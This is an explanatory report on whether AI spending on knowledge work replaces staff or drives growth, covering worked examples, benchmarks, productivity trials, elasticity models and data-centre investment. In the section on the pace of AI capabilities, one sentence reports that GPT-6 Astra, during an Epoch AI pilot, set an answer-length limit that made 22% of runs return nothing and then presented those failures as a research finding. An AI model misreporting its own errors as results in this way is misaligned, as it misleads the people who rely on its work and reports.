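# AI Spending on Knowledge Work: Labour Substitution or Faster Growth

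## The two outcomes and how they are measured

Knowledge work is paid work whose product is mainly information, in fields such as software, analysis, law, finance, administration and customer support. Companies now also buy artificial intelligence to do some of this work, and they can recoup the spending in two ways. In labour substitution, a company produces the same output with fewer employees and saves the wages. In the growth outcome, it keeps its employees, each of them produces more, and it sells the extra output. For example, if ten people can now do the work of a team of twelve, the company can let two people go (or stop replacing those who leave), or it can keep all twelve and find more work for them.

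AI spending here means what companies pay to use AI models and agents. An agent is a program built on a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps. Part of the spending goes on subscriptions for each employee. The rest is token spending, the charge for the tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model reads and writes. Prices for the strongest models are public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced a new model on 9 November, lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version.

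Companies such as Anthropic and the cloud providers also spend on AI, by investing in data centres and chips, and this is easily confused with users' spending on tokens. The suppliers are betting on future AI sales, which include those token purchases. Whether the bet pays off ultimately depends on whether users recoup their spending.

### Headcount, labour productivity and revenue per employee

Headcount is the number of people a company employs. It leaves out contractors and the staff of outside suppliers, so a company that outsources its customer support reports a lower headcount even if it uses no AI.

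Labour productivity is output divided by either the number of workers or the hours they work. The two measures can change by different amounts. If AI lets staff finish the same work by three in the afternoon, and the company neither gives them more to do nor cuts jobs, output per hour rises but output per worker stays the same. Companies seldom publish output in physical units, such as the number of contracts a legal department reviewed, so investors and researchers generally use revenue per employee instead. This is sales divided by headcount, so it can change when prices change, even if output per worker doesn't.

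Output equals headcount multiplied by output per worker. In terms of growth, then:

growth in output = growth in headcount + growth in output per worker

The sum is a good approximation for changes of a few per cent, but for large changes one has to multiply. A company that loses 20% of its staff and raises output per worker by 25% has 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0 times its old output, so it has not grown, although adding the percentages would suggest 5% growth. The identity is true by definition, so it cannot show what caused a change, but it can rule out some explanations. If a company's output is flat and its output per worker is rising, its headcount must be falling, so AI cannot be purely an aid to existing staff at that company.

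### An illustration with 100 employees

In this invented example, a company has 100 staff, revenue of $20m and a payroll of $12m, or $120,000 a person. AI makes the staff 25% more productive, so a given piece of work takes them 20% less time. The AI bill is $1m a year.

| | Before AI | Same output, fewer staff | Same staff, more output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Revenue | $20m | $20m | $25m |
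| Payroll | $12m | $9.6m | $12m |
| AI bill | none | $1m | $1m |
| Left after payroll and AI | $8m | $9.4m | $12m |
| Revenue per employee | $200,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Substitution saves $2.4m in wages, or $1.4m after the AI bill. Growth brings in $5m, or $4m after the bill. Revenue per employee is $250,000 in both cases, so an outsider needs at least separate figures for headcount and revenue to tell which happened.

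The growth column looks much better, but it assumes that customers buy the extra output at the old price and that no other cost rises with sales. If the company has to cut its price by about 10.4% to find buyers, the 100 staff bring in $22.4m and $9.4m is left over, exactly as much as if it had shed 20 people. Revenue per employee is then $224,000 in the growth case and $250,000 in the substitution case, although the staff are equally productive in both. Revenue per employee, the usual stand-in for productivity, is therefore biased here in favour of the company that cut jobs.

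Labour substitution is harder to detect when AI replaces hires the company would otherwise have made. Suppose sales would have reached $25m without AI, but only with 25 more people. With AI, the company reaches $25m with its existing 100. Its records show sales up by a quarter and nobody dismissed, exactly as in the last column of the table, but AI added nothing to sales. It saved the $3m in wages that the 25 extra people would have earned, which is labour substitution by any reasonable reading of the term. This case cannot be distinguished from the growth outcome using the company's own figures alone. That requires an estimate of what the company would have done without AI, usually drawn from similar companies that did not buy it.

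The two outcomes can also occur together. With 90 staff and $22.5m in sales, the company saves $1.2m in wages and gains $2.5m in revenue, and revenue per employee is again $250,000. It is also quite possible that neither occurs. If staff spend the time they save checking the AI's work, or doing nothing productive, output and headcount stay the same and the company is $1m worse off.

### From one company to the economy

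A result for one company may not hold for the economy. Suppose the company takes the first option, and the 20 people who leave find jobs elsewhere in which each still produces $200,000 worth of output. The company has substituted AI for labour, but the economy has $4m more output with the same number of people at work. Suppose instead that the company keeps everyone and takes its extra $5m of sales entirely from a rival, which economists call business stealing. If the rival also has sales of $200,000 per employee, it loses 25 jobs. The company reports growth without job losses, while total output stays the same and the economy has 25 fewer jobs.

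An undated essay in a Microsoft newsletter offers a simple map of the possibilities for a whole economy, with employment on one axis and growth on the other:

- High employment, high growth: AI extends what teams can do, total output grows, and demand for labour grows with it.
- High employment, low growth: companies adopt AI cautiously, productivity creeps up, and jobs are safe because little changes.
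- Low employment, high growth: output expands, but routine jobs such as data entry and basic accounting vanish, and a narrow group of skilled professionals takes most of the gain.
- Low employment, low growth: automation reduces the demand for labour without any real rise in productivity. Microsoft considers this the least likely of the four.

The map also works for a single company, except that pure labour substitution, the case of 80 staff and $20m in sales, falls in the last corner. Microsoft associates that corner with no productivity growth, but productivity in the example rose by 25%. A company that dismissed 20 people before productivity rose would be in the same corner, but its sales would fall to $16m and it would have $5.4m left after wages and the AI bill, down from $8m at the start. Microsoft allows that some recent layoffs in the technology sector may be early bets of this kind.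 It also claims that early adopters who use AI to augment their staff are hiring faster than those who automate for efficiency alone, but it gives no figures and sells AI to both groups. Even if the claim is true, a company that expects to grow has more reason to augment its staff, so the hiring may explain the choice of AI strategy rather than result from it.

Forecasters disagree about which corner is likely. *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Tawil, 2026), sorts them into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade, the "patient" expect slow change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it removes. Very roughly, these are the third, second and first corners of Microsoft's map. Tawil attributes the disagreement to two disputes, one about how quickly AI will become capable and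 spread through companies, the other about how strongly and how soon it will create new jobs. In a simplified example of the second dispute, a supermarket replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one employee who oversees them. If it serves as many customers as before, output per checkout worker quadruples and three jobs disappear. Tawil expects this pattern where demand for a product is more or less fixed, meaning its demand elasticity (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent) is close to zero.

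### How fast the technology has moved

The 25% in the illustration is an assumption, and the real figure depends on what AI can do at the time. The best single measure of AI's ability to do paid desk work is probably the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. They cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200 (the mean was $633). An AI agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Trained human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

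In October 2025 the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* records that the leading score rose during 2026 to 4.17% and then, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 15.8%. The product page for the current model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 41.3% for November 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Fable 5.1, the model it replaced, at 17.9%. This rise matters for evidence about jobs, because a study with data that stop at the end of 2025 covers a period when even the best available agents failed at nearly all such projects.

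Some of the climb comes from the set-up. For the 15.8% result, the Center for AI Safety ran the models inside developers' coding tools. Each agent had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its work until it had no more objections or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If every attempt had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, since only 15.8% passed, whereas professionals charged $633 for the average project. At a pass rate of 41.3%, the same budget comes to about $360 per accepted project. These figures are upper bounds on the AI's cost, but they exclude the labour of sorting good work from bad, which the Center could not automate. Its automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

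In building the index, Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that require dealing with other people, projects whose results take time to show, such as search-engine optimisation, and work that is hard to inspect on a web page, such as back-end programming. The remaining projects are mostly self-contained, unlike most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected scores on tests like this one to track real usefulness, but argued that even high scores would not imply the end-to-end automation of a profession.

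Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six models in October on Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards that apply to employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every one of the tasks would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A follow-up, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the newest models on Epoch's tasks, and again none met the standard for employees.

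Hong and colleagues removed one task, chart-making, from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If productivity gains mostly arrive one step at a time, and in some tasks long before others, a company with 100 staff that reaches a 25% productivity gain will find the spare hours spread across all of them. It would have to reorganise the work before it could cut 20 salaries.

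## When cheaper knowledge work cuts jobs and when it adds them

A company that buys AI may end up with fewer employees or more, depending mainly on how much of its working time AI speeds up and how much more its customers buy when its prices fall. The effect on jobs across the whole industry can be the opposite, because the company's new customers may have come from a rival.

### From a faster task to a more productive company

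Suppose AI doubles the speed of tasks that take 40% of a company's working time, such as drafting and summarising, and does nothing for the other 60%. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 + 20 = 80. In 100 hours the staff can therefore produce 1/(0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25 times as much, which is the 25% gain of the 100-person example. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of working time by a factor g:

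output per worker is multiplied by 1 / (1 − s + s/g)

The tasks that AI doesn't do limit the gain. If AI did the 40% ten times as fast, output per worker would rise by 56%, and if it did them instantly, by 67%. Doubling the speed of tasks that take 80% of working time would also raise output by 67%, so a company can gain as much from using a modest tool on twice as much of its work as from using an infinitely fast one on the original tasks. Time spent checking AI's work also reduces the gain. If the staff in the example spend ten of every 100 working hours on it, the gain falls from 25% to 12.5%.

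The formula applies when every unit of output needs the same mix of tasks. In practice, people shift towards whatever AI does well, so a programmer may write extra tests or build a small tool that would not have been worth the trouble before. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long software engineers would have needed to produce the same output without AI. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

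### What trials of AI at work measure

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI usually speeds up work by 20% to 60% in controlled studies and by 15% to 30% in most experiments at real workplaces. If the controlled-study gains applied to 40% of working time, output per worker would rise by only 7% to 18%.

AI's effect on productivity varies with the worker and the task. *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), a conference paper on why adopting AI need not raise productivity, cites a field study in which AI raised customer support agents' productivity by 15% on average, by up to 36% among the least skilled and hardly at all among the most experienced. It also cites an experiment in which management consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate than those who did not.

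In the best-known trial of AI in software development, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, collected the data between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 coding tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI.

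METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

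METR therefore thinks the measured speed-up is probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the developers expected AI to shorten the tasks they held back at least as much, the true average speed-up was higher.

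In a later survey, published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had multiplied the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR has some doubts about the size of these numbers. Its own staff, who know how far perceived gains have differed from measured ones in the past, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

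Even a perfect trial of task speed cannot show how AI affects headcount, because the same people do the work with and without it. A company whose programmers have become faster might cut jobs, or it might hire more programmers to build a backlog of features that customers would pay for. The choice depends on sales and prices, which the trial does not include.

### From productivity to jobs

To get from productivity to jobs, take a company whose only cost is wages and whose productivity rises by a factor A. Each unit now costs 1/A as much to make, and the company passes the whole saving on, so its price falls to 1/A of the old one. If demand elasticity is e, customers buy A^e times as many units. Each worker makes A times as many, so the company needs A^e / A, or

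jobs multiplied by A^(e−1)

For a gain of 25%, the price falls by 20%, and the outcome is as follows:

| Demand elasticity | Units sold | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | 20% fewer |
| 0.5 | 12% more | 11% fewer |
| 1 | 25% more | no change |
| 2 | 56% more | 25% more |

The turning point is an elasticity of 1 because customers then spend the same amount as before. All of that money goes on wages here, so the company can employ more people only if customers spend more in total.

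A company that keeps the whole saving as profit doesn't cut its price, so it sells the same amount as before and needs 20% fewer people, whatever the elasticity of demand. If it passes on half the saving, the price falls by 10%, and even at an elasticity of 2 it ends up with 1% fewer jobs, compared with 25% more if it passes on all of it. An expensive AI tool has the same effect. If the AI bill uses up half the wage saving, the cost of a unit falls by only 10%, and the company can't cut its price by more than that without a loss.

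Payroll is 60% of revenue in the 100-person example, so the 25% productivity gain lowers the price by only 12% if everything else in the price stays the same per unit. Jobs then fall by 9% if elasticity is 1 and rise by 3% if it is 2. They grow only when elasticity is above about 1.75. The rule that jobs grow when elasticity exceeds 1 is therefore too optimistic for most companies.

Whether companies use AI at all also depends on its cost. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that they will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, which is a stricter condition than AI being able to do the work. The worst case for workers is a tool only slightly cheaper than they are, because it replaces them but saves too little to lower prices much, so it brings in few new customers.

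Historical estimates of elasticity offer only limited reassurance about jobs. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, uses two centuries of data on US textiles, steel and cars. In each industry, automation at first coincided with job growth because demand was highly elastic, and later with job losses because customers had enough of the product. Bessen's summary for VoxEU gives the example of textiles. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothes, so people bought much more cloth when its price fell. By the mid-twentieth century closets were full, and further price cuts sold little extra cloth.

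Demand for software, legal advice or financial analysis could now resemble demand for cloth in 1820, when lower prices raised sales enough to add jobs, or in 1950, when they no longer did. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a paper on AI and software development, suggests that software could follow the 1820 pattern, because cheaper development makes many applications worthwhile that no one would have paid for before. The paper leaves open the empirical question of whether total demand will grow more than in proportion to the fall in cost. The answer probably differs by product, since a company needs only one set of audited accounts a year however cheap they become, but can always find another internal tool to build.

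High elasticity is also not enough to add jobs if AI can do the additional work. Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount used. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that for this to happen to an occupation, customers must respond strongly to price and the technology must not easily replace the workers. The formula assumes the second condition, because every extra unit needs some human time.

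*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops that condition and simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for jobs alongside people. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula gives 12% more jobs for a 25% gain, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. Of the 21.6 jobs that people lose in an average run, 13.0 are hires that companies no longer make and 8.6 are layoffs. The rise in unemployment shrinks to 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 at an elasticity of 8. AI does about a third of the work in either case, but when companies can grow quickly enough, they put it into new positions and keep their people. The market is artificial, so the exact thresholds mean little, but it is plausible that the more easily AI fills new posts, the more demand has to grow for people to keep their jobs.

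### From one company to its industry

A single company usually faces much more elastic demand than its industry does. An accountancy firm that cuts its fees by 20% draws clients from other firms, but if every firm makes the same cut, the only new business comes from people who previously did without an accountant.

Suppose an industry consists of ten identical companies with 100 staff each. The price elasticity of demand is 4 between companies, because customers switch readily, but only 0.5 for the industry's product as a whole. One company adopts AI, becomes 25% more productive and cuts its price by 20%, and the others do nothing. Under standard constant-elasticity demand, the adopter grows to about 176 staff and each rival shrinks to about 90, so the industry employs 985 people instead of 1,000. Most of the adopter's growth comes from customers it takes from rivals. A researcher who compared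 the adopter with its rivals would conclude that AI nearly doubles headcount, even though the industry has lost 15 jobs. When the other nine catch up, those customers return, every company has 89 staff and the industry employs 894, which is the 11% loss from the table.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) turns this into a theory of why companies may automate too much. In its model, a sector's total revenue depends on what workers earn and spend, so better AI raises output and lowers the price in proportion, leaving revenue unchanged. Each company still gains market share if it automates faster than the others, but because all of them do so, the gains cancel out and the sector automates more than is efficient. Better AI increases this excess. Consumers still benefit from lower prices, so the paper does not conclude that more capable AI makes people worse off overall. The result depends on the assumption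 that lost wages reduce spending in the same sector, which fits a large part of the economy better than, say, legal software.

When industry demand is inelastic, customers also have money left over. In the ten-company example, they spend about 11% less on the product once all ten companies have adopted AI. They will spend most of the savings on other things, which employs people in other industries.

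### Models of the whole economy

Most economy-wide estimates start from Hulten's theorem. It implies that the gain in total factor productivity (TFP, the output from a given amount of labour and capital together) is roughly the share of the economy's costs that AI affects times the average saving on those costs. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used it to estimate a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs. Tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP, companies can profitably automate 23% of those tasks, the average cost saving is 27%, and labour accounts for 53.5% of value added in the exposed work. Multiplying the four gives 0.66%.

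The Stone Center compares Acemoglu's estimate with a 2024 paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with inputs of 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% and got 6.8%. No single input explains the tenfold difference, because the first three are each 1.5 to 3 times Acemoglu's.

Later estimates differ mostly in the size of the saving. *AI Economics* (2026), a researcher's comparison from March, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one that Anthropic published in January. Both cover 18% to 20% of the wage bill. Acemoglu used experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which tasks went 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic used conversations with its model Claude, in which the apparent speed-up was 9 to 12 times, and estimated 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustment. The trials above are a reason to distrust speed-ups inferred from conversations, since people bring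 AI the tasks it is good at. But Acemoglu's inputs predate the rise in AI's pass rate on freelance projects from 2.5% to 41.3% within about a year.

Acemoglu's forecast has hardly changed. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that he expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with GDP 1% to 1.5% higher. He argued that automation raises productivity only where machines are significantly cheaper or better than people, and that the cost of integrating them can cancel out a marginal gain. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects similarly modest gains, with TFP and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and nearly 3% higher by 2055.

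Hulten's theorem gives an estimate of productivity but not of wages or unemployment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, models all three up to 2030. It divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, 62% of US employment) and all others. The cognitive group is broader than knowledge work because it includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants. In the model, AI either helps a cognitive worker with a task or takes the task over, and people who lose their jobs have to search for new ones, mostly outside their old field. The paper does not assign probabilities to its three scenarios.

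| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI does or assists those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where it does | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
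| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
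| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI does or assists 12% of all tasks, and Hulten's theorem gives a TFP gain of about 3%. GDP rises by more than twice that because companies also add 13.8% more capital, much of it computing equipment, which economists call capital deepening. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost exactly the same as without AI, so nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

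Cognitive employment falls in every scenario, largely because of the assumptions. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, so when AI makes a worker faster at something, demand absorbs only half of the freed time. They acknowledge that published estimates run from below 1 to above 1. A higher value would change the result less than one might expect. By the model's approximate formula, about nine-tenths of the movement out of cognitive jobs in the substantial scenario comes from tasks that AI takes over entirely, net of new ones, and the rest from workers becoming faster. The result therefore depends far more on how often AI replaces people and how many new tasks appear for them, and neither number is well known for 2030. As a guide, Korinek and colleagues used the share of Claude use that looked like delegation, which was about half in the chat product and three-quarters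 through the programming interface.

Whether cognitive workers lose wages or jobs depends on how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if pay fell at once to the level at which everyone could find work, cognitive wages would end up 42% below the no-AI path and 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly changed, their wages would be 2.8% above that path and their unemployment rate would be 24%. If higher returns attracted much less additional capital, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher.

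The model leaves out the mechanism at the centre of *The AI Layoff Trap*, in which people who lose their income spend less and others lose their jobs as a result. Its unemployment figures may therefore be too low for the harsher scenarios. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which would affect the occupations that are supposed to take in displaced workers.

All three scenarios start from the same position in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so current data provide little evidence about which one is right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with data mostly to June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged the effects on employment and aggregate productivity to be small so far, as would be expected under any of the three scenarios.

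Some models go well beyond the extreme scenario. In GATE, a model from Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, added investor uncertainty, obstacles to changing jobs and other frictions, and still found 12% growth when AI had automated 40% of tasks. They also conceded that the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely. The bottlenecks between tasks in GATE are about as strong as those in the Anthropic model, so much of the difference probably comes from other assumptions, such as that companies need no time to learn to use AI and that investment expands the AI workforce very quickly.

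Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's capabilities to keep surging. They regard 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, and at 4.7% the economy would double in 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on whatever AI automates. Whether spending stays high depends on demand elasticity across the economy. If contract reviews become ten times cheaper and clients buy only twice as many, clients spend a fifth as much on them as before, and further productivity gains in that work add very little to GDP.

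## How investors frame the payback on AI spending

If AI raises US productivity by 0.66% over ten years, as Daron Acemoglu estimates, the gain will be worth about $200bn a year in an economy of today's size. The five companies that build most AI data centres will spend almost four times that in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies sell worldwide and their buildings and chips last for years. Even so, the companies clearly expect customers to pay far more for AI than they do now.

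Every dollar an AI supplier earns is a cost to a customer. A business can pay from its existing technology budget, wages it no longer pays, extra sales or its profits. Shareholders will not put up with falling profits for long, and many investors think existing budgets and markets are too small. That leaves wages and extra sales, which correspond to labour substitution and faster growth. For Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, everything depends on one question, which he asked in the bank's podcast *The AI Investment Boom* (2026): "do the enterprises make or save money implementing AI?"

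One estimate of the AI market shows why investors look beyond existing budgets. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a June working paper by a Wharton finance professor and a co-author at the hedge fund Point72, cites figures from SpaceX's May filing to list its shares. SpaceX put the total market for AI at $26.5tn, including $600bn of digital advertising and $760bn of consumer subscriptions. Capturing both of those markets entirely would bring AI companies less than $1.4tn. About 86% of the total, $22.7tn, comes under "enterprise applications", and that number is an outside estimate of the size of the entire digital economy in 2026. It is an upper limit rather than a forecast, but it shows where AI companies hope to find revenue.

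### How much the largest companies are spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Wachter and Wachter collected capex figures for the five largest spenders from company filings and forecasts. The companies have since updated their guidance, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports it as of 30 October for all but Oracle.

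| Capex, $bn | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance in October | 2027, estimate in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle | 1,090 |

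Oracle spent $55.7bn in its financial year to May 2026, $5.7bn more than planned (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). Adding Oracle to the October guidance gives roughly $790bn for 2026, about twice the 2025 total.

These totals measure AI spending only roughly. They include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, cover spending worldwide, and combine different financial years, since Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May. They leave out xAI and smaller data-centre companies such as CoreWeave, which together spent about $38bn in 2025.

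Spending forecasts for 2027 have also risen. On 5 November, the investment bank Jefferies put analysts' average forecast for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $1.04tn, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Goldman Sachs strategists expect $1.2tn from the top five, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). The research firm TrendForce, which also counts four Chinese companies, forecasts more than $1.5tn, up from $957bn in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

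For years the largest companies could pay for AI spending with cash from their other businesses, but they now have less left over. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, meaning their operating cash after capex, fell to $62bn in the year to September from $209bn a year earlier. In the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. Alphabet had also committed to $924bn of future purchases. As free cash flow runs out, lenders have to judge the payback too. Jefferies noted that they had recently begun to charge more for the risk of lending to companies, and its strategist Christopher Wood thinks the capex race may peak in 2026 or at least pause.

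### What the investment reveals about expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter estimate AI's economic effect from the amount companies invest in it, whereas most estimates start from the tasks AI can do. They assume that managers expect the marginal investment, the last dollar a company puts into data centres, to exactly cover its cost, including a normal return for investors. If managers expected less, they would not spend that dollar. Wachter and Wachter can therefore infer from the amount spent how productive managers expect the assets to be.

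In the model, the AI sector produces output from capital and a productivity term, and the most profitable amount of capital is proportional to productivity. If companies want 2.7 times as much AI capital as before, they must believe that the sector has become 2.7 times as productive. The calculation takes three steps:

- Before the boom, the five companies spent $155bn a year. If that only replaced equipment that loses 25% of its value a year, they owned 155 / 0.25 = $620bn of capital.
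- Suppose they raise this to m times as much in 2024 and then maintain it until 2027. They have to replace $155bn of old equipment, add (m − 1) × 620 of new capital, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.
- Their capex over the four years adds up to $2,452bn (226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090). The sum comes out at that figure when m is 2.69.

The factor of 2.7 depends on when the money was spent. Most of the spending came towards the end of the period, so less of it went on replacing worn-out equipment. Wachter and Wachter calculate in a set of slides that allowing for this would raise the factor to between 3.4 and 5. The implied gain would also exceed 2.7 if companies expected profits above the normal return.

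The paper estimates AI's effect on GDP by multiplying the AI sector's share of output, about 3.1% before the boom, by the productivity gain. On this estimate, the sector adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. The paper also gives 2029 and 2030 each a 50% chance of another boom of the same size. AI adds about 20% to GDP if one of these booms arrives and 58% if both do, so the paper's range is 5 to 58 points of extra cumulative growth. Only the bottom of the range rests on the capex data. The 50% probabilities are an assumption, chosen because 50% expresses the greatest uncertainty.

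Share prices provide another estimate. In May the S&P 500 index traded at 94 times annual dividends. If investors require a return of 8% after inflation, that price makes sense only if dividends grow by about 7% a year indefinitely. Wachter and Wachter reproduce this growth rate by assuming a 4% chance of a new AI boom each year after 2030. The 7% figure is probably too high, because companies also return cash by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total payouts.

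Capex reflects what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare a possible AI bubble to the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, for which demand did not appear in time. They also consider a race in which companies invest as if their market shares could add up to more than 100%. To test this, they calculate the gain each company would need if its capex served only its own AI business. The gains remain large, from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

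Investors' favourite precedent is the American railways. Companies abandoned about 63% of peak track mileage, but only decades later, and GDP per head nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. AI spending has much less time to pay off. A railway built too early could still serve customers who came later, but the chips in a data centre lose most of their value within about four years.

Wachter and Wachter assume that wages adjust without friction, so their model does not show who loses work. Suppose a company outside the AI sector dismisses staff and pays the $1m it saves to an AI supplier. The supplier's output rises by $1m, but the company's contribution to GDP falls by the same amount because it now buys work it used to do itself. Total GDP rises only if the former employees produce something elsewhere. The model in effect assumes that they do, because it holds the output of the non-AI sector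 fixed. Its 5% gain is therefore consistent with either layoffs followed by quick rehiring or growth without layoffs.

### A rough payback calculation

The same figures give a rough idea of what AI has to earn. If a company needs a 15% return on its AI equipment and the equipment loses 25% of its value a year, each $100 of equipment has to make $40 a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. On $2.45tn of capex, that comes to about $980bn a year. This ignores the value that older equipment will have lost by the end of 2027, when the whole stock will be worth about $1.97tn. On that value, the figure is about $790bn a year. In the scenario with no further booms, Wachter and Wachter get $680bn a year on a somewhat smaller stock.

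The assumptions about return and depreciation matter at least as much as the amount spent:

| Required return | Depreciation a year | Needed each year on $2.45tn |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | $1,230bn |
| 15% | 25% | $980bn |
| 10% | 25% | $860bn |
| 15% | 12.6% | $680bn |
| none | 12.6% | $310bn |

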